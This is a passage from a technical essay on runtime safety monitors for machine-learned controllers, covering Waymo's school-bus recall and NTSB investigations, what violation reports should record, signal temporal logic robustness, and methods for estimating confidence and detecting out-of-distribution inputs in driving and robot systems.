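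Cars continued to pass buses even though this diagnosis seemed strong, as it identified a mechanism and a software release and explained why the behaviour appeared when it did. On 24 November 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, cited 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district. By late January the district had documented 23, with video from bus-mounted cameras (Education Week, 2026).

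Some of the early evidence against the fix is weak. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* quotes a district memo of 20 November that lists five violations after a letter from Waymo dated 5 November. Waymo was installing the update until 17 November, so some or all of those cars may have been running the old software.

An incident on 12 January 2026 is more informative. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Waymo's diagnosis in the recall concerned cars that the software moved because they seemed to be in the way. This car moved after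 a person gave it a wrong answer, which correcting the software's priorities would not necessarily prevent. The NTSB's preliminary report doesn't explain why the assistant answered "No", and the agency has not yet determined the probable cause. According to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026), the NTSB has since added an incident from 25 March to the investigation.

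On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the recall fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

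The official documents don't establish that Waymo's diagnosis was wrong, and a recall query isn't a finding that the fix failed. Waymo may have correctly identified one cause while others, such as mistaken remote assistance, remained. The incident count is also hard to interpret without a rate, because the faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks and the period since the fix is much longer. If there had been 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the following 30 weeks, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than half. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, evidently because it saw the need for a rate.

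Waymo diagnosed a cause, updated its whole fleet and filed a recall, yet its cars still passed buses that were loading children, and a year after the update NHTSA was asking why. A builder should therefore check whether the violation has stopped, whatever its cause, and not only whether the diagnosed mechanism is gone. An independent answer can take a long time. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

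A company can limit harm by restricting operation until the diagnosis is complete. The Austin district demanded that Waymo stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off hours, but Waymo disagreed. Waymo did restrict driving in 2026, when its cars were entering closed construction zones on freeways. Its recall report (Waymo, 2026) describes restricting freeway driving until the company could identify and address the root causes. NHTSA lists the restriction as an interim measure while Waymo developed the software remedy.

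### Confidence values and redacted records

None of the published findings in these three cases used the controller's own confidence. The Texas report relies on the pedal and the speed, the Tempe log table lists classifications without probabilities, and the Waymo documents describe decisions and a remote assistant's answer. NHTSA came closest when it asked Waymo for at least 30 seconds of video before each potential violation, the car's planned paths, its predictions for other road users and a brief explanation of each decision. Where those didn't fully explain the behaviour, Waymo had to provide anything else that had influenced the decision. This could include confidence values, but none of the 12 requests mentions them. The Waymo car's question to its remote assistant suggests it was uncertain about the bus, although the NTSB doesn't say what triggered the question.

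These three cases don't show that confidence values are useless to investigators. In Tempe, they might have helped explain why the classifier switched labels, which stayed unexplained. If it had switched from 51% "vehicle" to 51% "other", it would have been undecided, and the planner could have considered both possibilities. A switch from 95% "vehicle" to 95% "other" would instead suggest that the classifier was confidently inconsistent, and the engineers would need to look at its training.

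Outside researchers often can't get basic facts. In the Waymo query, NHTSA marked the manufacturer's incident count and the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders can't tell from that filing whether the rate fell after the fix. NHTSA's 2021 crash-reporting order also let companies claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and the written account of the crash.

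Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, ask what the public can learn from such redacted records and identify three more deadly crashes in which Tesla's software was reported as engaged. The software was engaged in the Texas crash too, and only the pedal data showed that the driver had overridden it. If a record shows that the software was engaged but the account of the crash is blacked out, a researcher can't tell whether the driver overrode it.

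## What the monitor should record and report

A violation report is the structured record that a monitor produces for one safety violation. In the Texas crash, a pedal reading distinguished a driver's override from a software failure. A builder can't know in advance which reading will matter next time, but the assumptions in the safety argument are a good place to start when choosing what to record. The four braking cases above all end 5.3 m from the line, but a builder could distinguish them using the measured deceleration, the time from alarm to braking, a second position measurement, and the heading at the moment of the alarm.

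### The fields

Existing rules and papers supply most of the list. The EU's rules for driverless vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426 on EUR-Lex, name 17 kinds of event that the driving system must log, such as the start of an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision or a request to a remote operator. Each entry has a time, a position, the software version and, where appropriate, a reason. (The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated parking but did not change this list.)

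*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) comes closer to a full violation report. Its monitor sends a machine-readable message with each violation, containing the rule's identifier and plain-English wording, the margin, a trace of the responsible signals, and a minimal suggested repair. Yang and Wang tested how well the monitor detects violations, but not whether the message helps anyone find a cause. The message would probably be too narrow for the taxiing aircraft, because the only signal in the 5 m rule is the offset, and a trace of the offset contains nothing about the shadow, the confidence or the steering motor. A builder should leave out the suggested repair, because the broken rule alone doesn't show whether the brakes or the computer need replacing.

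In the table below, "proposed here" marks content that goes beyond these sources and EASA's guidance.

| Field | Question it answers | Why include it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property broken, with its exact limit | Which rule failed? | The same run can pass a 50-foot limit and fail a 30-foot one | Yang and Wang |
| Start, duration and worst margin | When, for how long and how far? | Brushing the limit and leaving the taxiway call for different responses | EASA for time and severity; duration proposed here |
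| Inputs and commands | What did the network receive and command? | Investigators can replay the event | EASA |
| Decision confidence and safety confidence over the preceding seconds | Was there a warning, and how early? | A late alarm and a missing alarm have different causes | EASA for the result of the confidence check; storing the values, and safety confidence, proposed here |
| Operating conditions, check by check | Did the designers build the network for these conditions? | The answer directs the search towards the training data or towards whoever allowed the run | EASA |
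| Assumptions of the safety argument | Which one was false? | Each needs a different repair | Proposed here |
| Monitor verdicts and switching times | Did the monitor act soon enough? | Separates a late switch from a weak backup | EASA for verdicts; Regulation 2022/1426 for emergency manoeuvres |
| Backup and human actions | Who or what was in control? | An override can account for the whole event | EASA and Regulation 2022/1426 |
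| Versions of model, monitor and calibration data | What exactly was running? | A replay with the wrong version can mislead | Regulation 2022/1426 for software; calibration data proposed here |

Calibration data are the past cases engineers use to set the monitor's probabilities. They need their own version number because new calibration data can change a reported probability from 92% to 85% even when the network stays the same.

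The switching field may need more than one timestamp. On the NASA tracker, He and Schumann's monitor can switch from one network to another or to the fallback, and it can phase in the change to avoid a jolt. During the transition, the wheels may not exactly follow either controller's command. The recorder should therefore store each controller's command and the command the actuators received.

### The size of a violation

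The size of a violation is the worst safety margin during the event. If the aircraft's largest deviation is 6.7 m and the limit is 5 m, the size is 5 − 6.7 = −1.7 m.

Many properties involve time as well as distance. Engineers often write them in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about how measurements change over time. An STL formula gives a true-or-false verdict and also a number, called its robustness. The sign of the robustness gives the verdict, and its magnitude gives the extent. A simple comparison such as 5 − |p| ≥ 0 has the robustness 5 − |p|, and a few rules extend this to longer formulas:

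- "Always" takes the smallest value over the period.
- "Eventually" takes the largest value over the period.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Not" reverses the sign.

The taxiing property is "always 5 − |p| ≥ 0", so its robustness is the smallest margin over the run, which is −1.7 m here. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) gives the same calculation for a signal that must stay at or below 1.1. One run comes within 0.048 of the limit and scores +0.048, while another exceeds it by up to 0.198 and scores −0.198. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats a score of exactly zero as inconclusive, so the designer has to state whether touching the limit counts as a violation. In the taxiing example, exactly 5 m is allowed.

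STL is more useful for properties with a deadline. Boeing's weakened taxiing requirement can be written as "eventually, within 10 s, always 1.5 − |p| ≥ 0". Starting the "always" period later never lowers the robustness, so the robustness is the worst margin from the tenth second onwards. An aircraft that starts 8 m out and whose largest deviation after ten seconds is 1.2 m has a robustness of +0.3 m.

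Robustness can mislead when a property contains a condition. Suppose the aircraft must reach a deceleration of 2 m/s² within one second whenever its offset exceeds 3.95 m. The offset peaks at 4.05 m, and the aircraft reaches only 1.5 m/s². The standard rules give a robustness of −0.1, because staying 0.1 m closer to the line would also have satisfied the property. This score suggests a near miss, although the braking fell short by a quarter. It also depends on the units, because the rules compare metres with metres per second squared. Yamaguchi and colleagues' monitoring tool has a variant that holds the inputs fixed and scores only the outputs. With the offset as the input, the score is −0.5, which is the braking shortfall.

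The worst margin also ignores duration, so an aircraft that is 1.7 m over the limit for half a second scores the same as one that stays there for twenty seconds. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) surveys measures that combine distance and time, and adds a new one. A planner needs a combined number to rank possible paths, but an investigator can learn more from the margin and the duration separately.

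The monitor can report a violation of an "always" requirement immediately, but for a "within ten seconds" requirement it may have to wait the full ten seconds. The report should therefore give both the time of the violation and the time of the verdict. It should also label the margin as an estimate because, as He and Schumann note, the signals their monitor uses can't contain the true position. Investigators may later use tyre marks or airport video to correct the −1.7 m figure.

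### Why confidence should be stored live

The monitor should record the confidence value it acted on, even when storage is short. Anyone with the saved image and the network's weights can recompute the confidence, but the result may differ from the live value. Suppose the alarm triggers when confidence falls below 90%. If the live value was 89.98% and the recomputed value is 90.01%, an investigator who has only the recomputed value would conclude that the monitor malfunctioned when it raised the alarm.

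Small differences like this are normal. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1 when computed from left to right, but 0 if the computer combines the last two terms first. Different processors and software libraries add in different orders. Larger differences can come from image compression, from confidence estimates that use random numbers, and from methods that combine several recent images when the recorder has not saved all of them.

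A recomputed confidence value also doesn't show when the live value reached the monitor. If the live value fell to 40% but arrived 0.8 seconds late, the recomputed value would show a clear warning but not the delay.

Recomputing is still a good check. If the recomputed value agrees with the live one to several digits, the investigators probably have the right image, weights and software. A gap of twenty percentage points suggests a wrong version, corrupted memory or a missing input. This comparison requires storing the live value, which takes 4.8 kB a minute for a four-byte number recorded 20 times a second.

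### Storage and what to drop

Forty numbers are enough for the aircraft's position and motion, the commands, the actuators' responses, both kinds of confidence and the main checks. At four bytes each, 20 times a second for 60 seconds, they take:

40 × 4 × 20 × 60 = 192,000 bytes, or 192 kB

Camera frames of 200 kB each, at the same rate for the same period, take:

200 kB × 20 × 60 = 240,000 kB, or 240 MB

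An hour of the numbers takes about 11.5 MB, so a builder can keep them for the whole run, which fits EASA's call for continuous recording. The builder needs to limit only the images, which take 1,250 times as much space.

CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) warns that storing non-essential data could inflate cloud costs and complicate vehicle designs. CLEPA represents suppliers, who would bear some of these costs. Its objection is reasonable for hours of video but weak for 192 kB of numbers.

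The builder should first drop data that the monitor never used and investigators can recompute, such as the network's internal activations, and then keep fewer images. Keeping every frame for the 20 seconds around the violation and two frames a second for the other 40 seconds reduces 240 MB to 96 MB.

The builder should keep every processed image that the network receives. A minute of the stress-testing network's 128-pixel images takes up only 154 kB in greyscale. Investigators also need some of the full frames, because nobody could recognise dirt on the lens in 128 pixels.

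### When to start and what to save

The window has to begin before the first error. In the shadow example, the aircraft drifts for just under six seconds when it points 2° outward, but it would drift for about 11.5 seconds at 1°.

UN News (2026) reports that global rules from June 2026 require automated vehicles to carry a data storage system. A proposed correction to the draft rules, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), made camera images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. That window would include the start of the 2° drift, with about a second to spare, but miss the start of the 1° drift. For the taxiing aircraft, recording from 45 seconds before the violation to 15 seconds after it would cover both drifts and the braking. A window this short will not show a lens getting dirtier over a month, so the designer also needs the long-term trend data.

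The monitor should save a window of data for every violation, every switch to the backup controller and every human override. Conventional crash recorders typically store data only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags, according to TRL's *Preparing for UN ADS regulation*. A similar trigger would miss an aircraft that rolled gently onto the grass.

Near misses are harder to define, and a UN working group was still trying to clarify the concept in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. On a taxiway, a margin below 1 m would be a workable definition. The monitor should also save some randomly chosen windows from ordinary runs, so that an investigator who finds 70% confidence before a violation can tell whether that value is unusual.

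### Clocks and protection against alteration

Regulation 2022/1426 permits timestamps to be wrong by up to one second, in which time the taxiing aircraft rolls 10 m. Two devices that meet this standard can disagree by two seconds, so an investigator might be unable to tell whether the monitor switched before or after the aircraft crossed the limit. The regulation requires entries with the same timestamp to show their order, but this helps little when the entries come from devices with different clocks. In Tempe, the classifications and predictions sometimes changed within a tenth of a second.

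All the equipment on board should share one clock, accurate to a few milliseconds. For each command, the log should also record when the camera took the image the command was based on, because a command based on an old image may be correct for a place the aircraft has already left. Linking the clock to standard time lets investigators match the log with airport camera footage and radio recordings.

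The sampling rate limits precision too. For crash recorders, the UN working group chose ten samples a second over two, despite industry objections about the burden. At 10 m/s, that means one sample every metre instead of one every five metres.

Regulation 2022/1426 also requires protection against manipulation, such as erasing data. When the memory is full, new entries may overwrite the oldest ones. An operator could therefore destroy the evidence just by continuing to use the aircraft, so the recorder should lock the data from around the time of a violation until someone has copied it.

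A hash chain makes alterations visible. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and each record in the chain includes the hash of the record before it. If someone changes one record, its hash no longer matches the one in the next record. A person who controls the recorder could hide a change by recomputing the chain, so the recorder should send its latest hash to an outside party soon after the event.

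EASA notes that sending the data to a dedicated recorder is often preferable to storing them in the AI-based system. The data can then survive a failure of the computer running the network. These measures don't make the data accurate, since a hash chain also protects wrong sensor readings.

### Reading confidence and operating conditions together

Decision confidence and the status of the operating conditions are more informative together than separately. Each combination suggests a hypothesis and a first check.

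| Decision confidence | Operating conditions | Hypothesis | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Inside | The network learned something wrong, or the fault lies elsewhere | Was the command actually wrong? |
| High | Outside | The confidence value does not respond to unfamiliar inputs | Does it stay high on other images from outside the conditions? |
| Low | Inside | The network met a difficult case, and the threshold, switch or backup failed to deal with it | When did the alarm come, and what followed? |
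| Low | Outside | The network was unsuited to the conditions, and the run should not have started or continued | Who or what allowed it? |

These are hypotheses to test, and any of them can be wrong. If the steering motor stalls on a clear morning, the report will probably show that confidence was high and that the car was inside its operating conditions. An engineer who went straight to retraining the network would waste months, when comparing the commanded and actual steering angles would have revealed the stall in minutes.

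The status of the operating conditions can also be wrong, because "inside" only means that every check passed. If the monitor checks brightness but not shadows, it will report the shadow on the taxiway as inside the conditions. The violation then goes in the first row when it may belong in the second.

Confidence values varied widely in Yang and Wang's simulations of a pedestrian detector. The detector failed in 31 of 100 difficult scenarios, and their monitor caught 29 of the failures. In the other two, the detector labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. In another scenario, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian, and the confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. When glare saturated the camera, the detector missed a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. A detector has no confidence value to report for a pedestrian it doesn't find, so the recorder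 must store "no value" separately from "low".

The diagnosis can also depend on which moment the investigator examines. In the shadow example, decision confidence might be 99% when the network first gives a wrong command, then fall to 40% as the aircraft nears the edge and the view becomes unfamiliar. An investigator who looked only at the value at 5 m would choose a low-confidence row and start by checking the alarm threshold. Investigators should use the value at the first wrong command, which they can find only if the recording goes back that far.

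## Confidence in a single control decision

The 99% and 40% in the shadow example are invented, and a builder needs a way to produce real confidence figures because a steering network doesn't output them. Its last layer computes a weighted sum and outputs only a steering angle, such as −3.1°, whether the camera shows a clean centreline or thick fog.

Imitation learning usually trains the network to minimise the squared difference between its commands and the expert's. The best output under that rule is the average of the expert's commands for similar images, which doesn't show how much those commands vary. If the expert steers 10° left around an obstacle half the time and 10° right the other half, the network learns to steer straight at it.

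A network that chooses from a fixed list, such as "left", "straight" and "right", outputs a value between 0 and 1 for each option. The values add up to 1, but they aren't reliable probabilities. Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2020) warn in *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* that the values can be too high, even for wrong answers.

### Noise and missing training data

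A command can be uncertain because of noise or because of missing training data. Noise is ambiguity that remains however many examples engineers collect. If rubber marks hide the centreline, the same image could come from an aircraft 1 m to the left or 1 m to the right, and another million images wouldn't settle which. Training data are missing when the examples don't determine the right command, as when a network trained in the morning meets afternoon shadows. Afternoon images would reduce that uncertainty. (The technical terms are aleatoric uncertainty for noise and epistemic uncertainty for missing data.)

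Reducing noise may require a better camera or a second sensor, while filling gaps in the data requires more examples. The available scores don't cleanly separate these two sources of uncertainty. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) notes that many scores labelled as measures of missing data also respond to noise.

### Output probabilities and entropy

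If the network already outputs probabilities, the cheapest score is their entropy, which measures how widely they are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 0.16 bits for probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, and 1.58 bits for three equal probabilities. Some large robot controllers build each command from several discrete tokens, each with its own probabilities. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes combining the tokens' uncertainties by either averaging them or taking the highest. Averaging can hide one very uncertain token among several confident ones.

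For a continuous command, engineers can train the network to output a spread σ alongside the command μ. They replace the squared error with this penalty, where y is the expert's command:

log σ + (y − μ)² / 2σ²

A large σ reduces the penalty for a big error but increases the first term, so the network's loss is lowest when σ matches the size of its typical errors. Suppose the output is μ = −3.1° and σ = 0.6°. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is a 90% chance that the correct angle is within 1° of the command. This probability is a decision confidence in the sense used here.

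Other controllers generate commands at random from a learned distribution, and the monitor can draw several samples for the same image. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) explain in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* why the variance of the samples can mislead. Suppose five of ten samples steer 10° left around an obstacle and five steer 10° right. The standard deviation is 10°, although both choices are fine. If the ten samples are spread evenly between −9° and +9°, the standard deviation is only 5.7°, although most of the samples hit the obstacle. Entropy ranks the cases correctly. With 2° bins, it is 1 bit for the two clear choices and 3.3 bits for the even spread.

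Entropy and σ are often unreliable on unfamiliar images. The same network produces both them and the command, so a problem that affects the command can affect them too. For example, with the shadow on the taxiway, the network could output 0° with a σ of 0.3°.

### Disagreement among several networks

An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train for the same task from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree where the training data determine the command and to differ where the data leave it open. For M networks with commands a₁ to a_M and average ā, the usual score is the standard deviation:

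s = √[(1/M) Σ (aₘ − ā)²]

On a clear image, five networks might command −2.9°, −3.0°, −3.1°, −3.2° and −3.3°, so s is 0.14°. On an afternoon image they might command −6°, −3°, −2.5°, 0.5° and 1°, and s rises to 2.5°.

Five networks take five times the training and five times the computation in operation. The extra computation is trivial for the taxiing network with 32 hidden units but substantial for a large robot controller. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a variant that takes less computation. It makes small changes to the weights of one trained model and compares the resulting commands.

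Agreement among the networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all five learned from the same images. If none of those images had a shadow across the line, all five may steer straight ahead when one appears.

### Bayesian estimates and NASA's confidence tool

Bayesian methods treat the weights themselves as uncertain. Some settings of the weights fit the training data better than others, and the prediction averages over all of them:

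p(a | x, D) = ∫ p(a | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here a is the command, x the image, w the weights and D the training data. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a realistic network. A common approximation for small networks is:

variance of the command = noise variance + gᵀA⁻¹g

The vector g contains the effect of each weight on this command, and the matrix A describes how tightly the training data constrain the weights. The second term is large when the command depends on weights that the data barely constrain. But A has a row and a column for every weight, so for the taxiing network, which has two million parameters, A would have four trillion entries.

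Engineers of larger networks often use dropout instead, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this in operation. It runs the same image through the network perhaps 30 times and uses the spread of the 30 commands as a measure of uncertainty. This needs only one network, ideally one trained with dropout, but 30 times the computation. The spread depends on the share of units the engineer chooses to switch off. Keller and colleagues point out that such estimates can follow the noise in the data more closely than the amount of data.

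NASA used the Bayesian approach on an F-15 flight controller in the early 2000s. The conventional part of the controller calculated control-surface movements from a model of the aircraft. If a surface broke, the model no longer matched the aircraft, so a neural network learned a correction during the flight. Gupta and Schumann's tool, described in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, drew a band around the correction that should contain the true value with 95% probability.

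Three simulated flights each included a pilot command at 1.5 seconds. On the undamaged aircraft, the band widened a little while the network adapted and then narrowed again. In the other two flights, a control surface jammed at the same moment as the command, and the band became much wider. One of these aircraft was close to its stability limit, which showed in the large waves in the network's output and the very wide band.

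Gupta, Guenther and colleagues later simulated the failure of a canard, a small surface ahead of the wing. The band widened sharply, then narrowed over the following pilot commands as the network learned to compensate. A network with fixed weights cannot adapt this way, so if afternoon light widens its band, the band stays wide until the light changes or engineers retrain the network.

Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, suggested using the band to decide when to start and stop the network's learning. They also noted that the tool can't distinguish the best solution from one that is only better than its close neighbours. The network may therefore be wrong even when a narrow band shows that its learning has settled.

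### Distance from the training data

A monitor can also directly measure how far an input is from the training examples. Comparing raw pixels works poorly because a small change in brightness alters all of them. Most methods therefore compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network computes from an image before producing its output.

Keller and colleagues first define the similarity of two embeddings z and z′ as k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²), where ℓ sets the scale. Their score is:

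u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z)

Z stands for the stored training embeddings, K contains their similarities to one another, and λ is a small constant. With a single training example and a negligible λ, the score reduces to 1 − k². It is 0 at the example itself, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ, and almost exactly 1 at 3ℓ. The formula does not use commands, so the builder needs only the training inputs and access to the network's internal values.

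Römer and colleagues measure how unfamiliar an input is, without storing training examples. They train a network on familiar data to imitate the outputs of a second network, which has random, fixed weights. The imitation tends to be worse on unfamiliar inputs, so they use the size of the error as the score.

Distance scores take little compute but depend on the embedding. If the network processes a shadowed line much like bare tarmac, the image's embedding may be close to those of ordinary images and so get a small distance score. An unfamiliar input can also be harmless, such as a taxiway with a new colour of grass beside it.

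### Conformal prediction

A distance of 4.2 or an entropy of 1.3 bits is hard to interpret without knowing which values are normal. Conformal prediction turns any such score into a probability with a guarantee. It needs a nonconformity score, which is any number that is larger for stranger inputs, and a calibration set of ordinary examples that engineers kept out of training.

The monitor computes the score of each of the n calibration examples, then the score of the new input, and calculates:

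p = (number of calibration scores at least as large + 1) / (n + 1)

If exactly one of 99 calibration images has a larger score than the new image, the p-value is (1 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.02, where the added 1s count the new image itself. If the new image is ordinary, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance of a p-value of 0.02 or less is at most 2%.

A p-value of 0.02 means that at most 2% of ordinary images would look this strange, not that the command has a 2% chance of being right. The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed errors, so even a random number used as the score would satisfy it.

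The size of the calibration set also limits how small the p-value can be. With 99 examples it can't fall below 0.01, so a slightly odd image and a completely black one can receive the same value. The recorder should therefore store the raw score as well.

The same idea can produce a confidence for a single decision. Engineers compare the network's commanded angles with the correct ones on 99 calibration images and sort the errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 1°, the correct angle for a new image is within 1° of the command with at least 90% probability. This probability is an average over all images. If 95% of images are clear and the rest are shadowed, an interval that contains the correct angle for 94% of the clear images but only 14% of the shadowed ones still reaches 90% overall.

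Given a list of options, Boursinos and Koutsoukos calculate a p-value for each and keep those above a threshold. If one option remains, it counts as a confident answer. If several remain, they trigger an alarm. If none remain, the input may be unlike anything in the training data. An investigator can use the difference between several and none to roughly distinguish an ambiguous image from an unfamiliar one.

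### Why a closed loop strains the guarantee

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration examples and the new one were equally likely to come in any order, like cards from a shuffled deck. Successive camera frames violate this assumption because, at 20 frames a second and 10 m/s, the aircraft moves only half a metre between them, so one strange frame usually precedes another. The network's commands make this worse, because steering slightly wrong takes the aircraft to places that the calibration runs never reached, and its next images come from there.

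One remedy is to treat a whole run as a single example and score it by its highest-scoring frame. Runs on different days can be exchangeable even though their frames aren't. The builder then needs 99 runs instead of five seconds of video.

Adaptive conformal inference instead adjusts the threshold during operation. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use it because the states and actions along a trajectory are not exchangeable. If α is the permitted error rate, the rule is:

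αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

The term errₜ is 1 if the last prediction interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise. Each miss lowers αₜ, which widens the next interval. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, the average error rate over T steps is within 19/T of 10%. At 20 steps a second, the average over an hour is within 0.03 percentage points of 10%, but the bound allows an error rate of up to 26% over the six seconds of the shadow drift. The rule also needs the true value one step later. The taxiing monitor could calculate it from its independent position estimate, but many robots have no independent estimate.

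### The Vanderbilt detectors

A single small p-value is a poor reason to raise an alarm, because at 20 frames a second, a 2% threshold would produce about 24 false alarms a minute on ordinary images. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore combine many p-values. They present two detectors, which differ in the score used to compute the p-values.

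The autoencoder version uses a network that compresses each camera image and rebuilds it N times with random variations. Each rebuilding error gives a p-value. The other version, SVDD, uses a network trained to map ordinary images close to a central point. The distance from that point gives one p-value per image, and the detector combines the p-values from the last N images.

Both then calculate a martingale, which works like a gambler's fortune in a fair game:

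M = ∫₀¹ Π ε pᵢ^(ε−1) dε

When the p-values are independent and evenly distributed between 0 and 1, each factor ε p^(ε−1) averages 1, so the fortune has no tendency to grow. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.02 multiplies the fortune by 3.5, and ten in a row multiply it by about 305,000. Ten values of 0.5 shrink it to 0.03. The integral averages over every ε, so that the designer doesn't have to choose one. (Cai and Koutsoukos leave the added ones out of their p-value formula. A p-value can then be exactly zero, which makes M infinite unless the software handles that case.)

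The autoencoder version adds a cumulative sum, which carries evidence from one frame to the next:

S ← max(0, S + log M − δ), with an alarm when S > τ

Subtracting the constant δ at each frame keeps the sum S low during normal operation. In one reported setting, N = 10, δ = 6 and the alarm threshold τ is 156. If every p-value is 0.02, log M is about 13.9, so S rises by 7.9 per frame and crosses the threshold after 20 frames.

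The tests of both detectors used a driving simulator. A car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h had to brake for a stopped car about 100 m ahead, and a network estimated the distance from camera images. The network's training set contained 8,160 images with light rain, and another 2,040 were used for calibration. In 92 of 200 test episodes, the rain became heavier than in training. In one of these, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 m and the car crashed.

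Neither detector missed any of the 92 episodes, and false alarms occurred in at most two of the other 108. The average delay was between 12 and 21 frames, or roughly 0.6 to 1 second, during which the car travels up to 28 m. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for thresholds that gave a short delay and don't mention using separate episodes for this search, so the results probably somewhat overstate the detectors' performance.

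In a second test, attackers misled a self-driving network by painting lines on the road. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105 episodes, but the car crashed in only 69. The other 36 alarms correctly flagged unusual input but would count as false alarms if used to predict crashes.

The SVDD version took about 2 ms per frame, no longer than the driving network. The autoencoder took 37 ms with N = 10 and 75 ms with N = 20, and the latter is too slow for the braking system's 50 ms cycle. The autoencoder's N p-values also come from one image, so they are not independent evidence. Its martingale rose when it reconstructed a speed-limit sign badly. The SVDD version, which averages over successive images, reacted less.

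*Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) also combines conformal p-values with a martingale, because a single example is not a robust basis for an alarm.

### Failure detection in learned robots

Recent studies mostly concern robot arms that learned household or assembly tasks from demonstrations. In these studies, "failure" means an unfinished task, such as a dropped part, which is not necessarily a safety violation.

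Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained their detectors only on successful runs, because nobody can list every way a robot may fail. They compared nine scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They used conformal prediction to set a threshold that varied during each run. The baselines included STAC, which draws 256 possible action sequences at each step and checks whether they are consistent with the previous step's.

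The best score in each case averaged a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raise no alarm, so guessing scores 50%. A builder must choose one score in advance, and so should expect somewhat lower accuracy. The paper's new score, which estimates how probable an observation is among successful runs, was the most consistent. It took 0.04 seconds per step on one task, against 1.45 seconds for STAC. STAC also usually raised its alarm after a successful run would have ended.

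When conditions on the real robots changed, for instance when the towel was crumpled, thresholds from the original conditions often flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. New thresholds for each setting helped, but calculating them required successful runs in that setting.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by varying the calibration runs. They started with SAFE, a small network that estimates the risk of failure from a robot controller's internal values and needs examples of failures. They added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions, either to the calibration set alone or to the training set as well. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over nine thresholds, for the robot controllers π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

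| Test | SAFE | Varied calibration | Varied training and calibration | Alarm on every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Real robot, π0 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Real robot, π0-FAST | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The variations helped in every setting, but on the real robot with π0, even the improved detector had a lower F1 score than one that flags every run as a failure. Flagging every run scores well there because more than half of the runs failed. On an aircraft that leaves the taxiway once in 1,000 runs, it would have an F1 score of 0.002, so a builder can't apply these scores to a system that rarely fails.

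A small calibration set can cause a detector to miss failures even when conditions haven't changed. The real-robot tests in *VLA-FAIL* (2026) used 20 calibration runs and a 5% significance level. Outliers led some detectors to miss failures, and one detector caught none with one of the controllers. With 20 runs, the usual formula sets the 5% threshold at the highest calibration score, so one run with an unusually high score can keep the alarm from going off.

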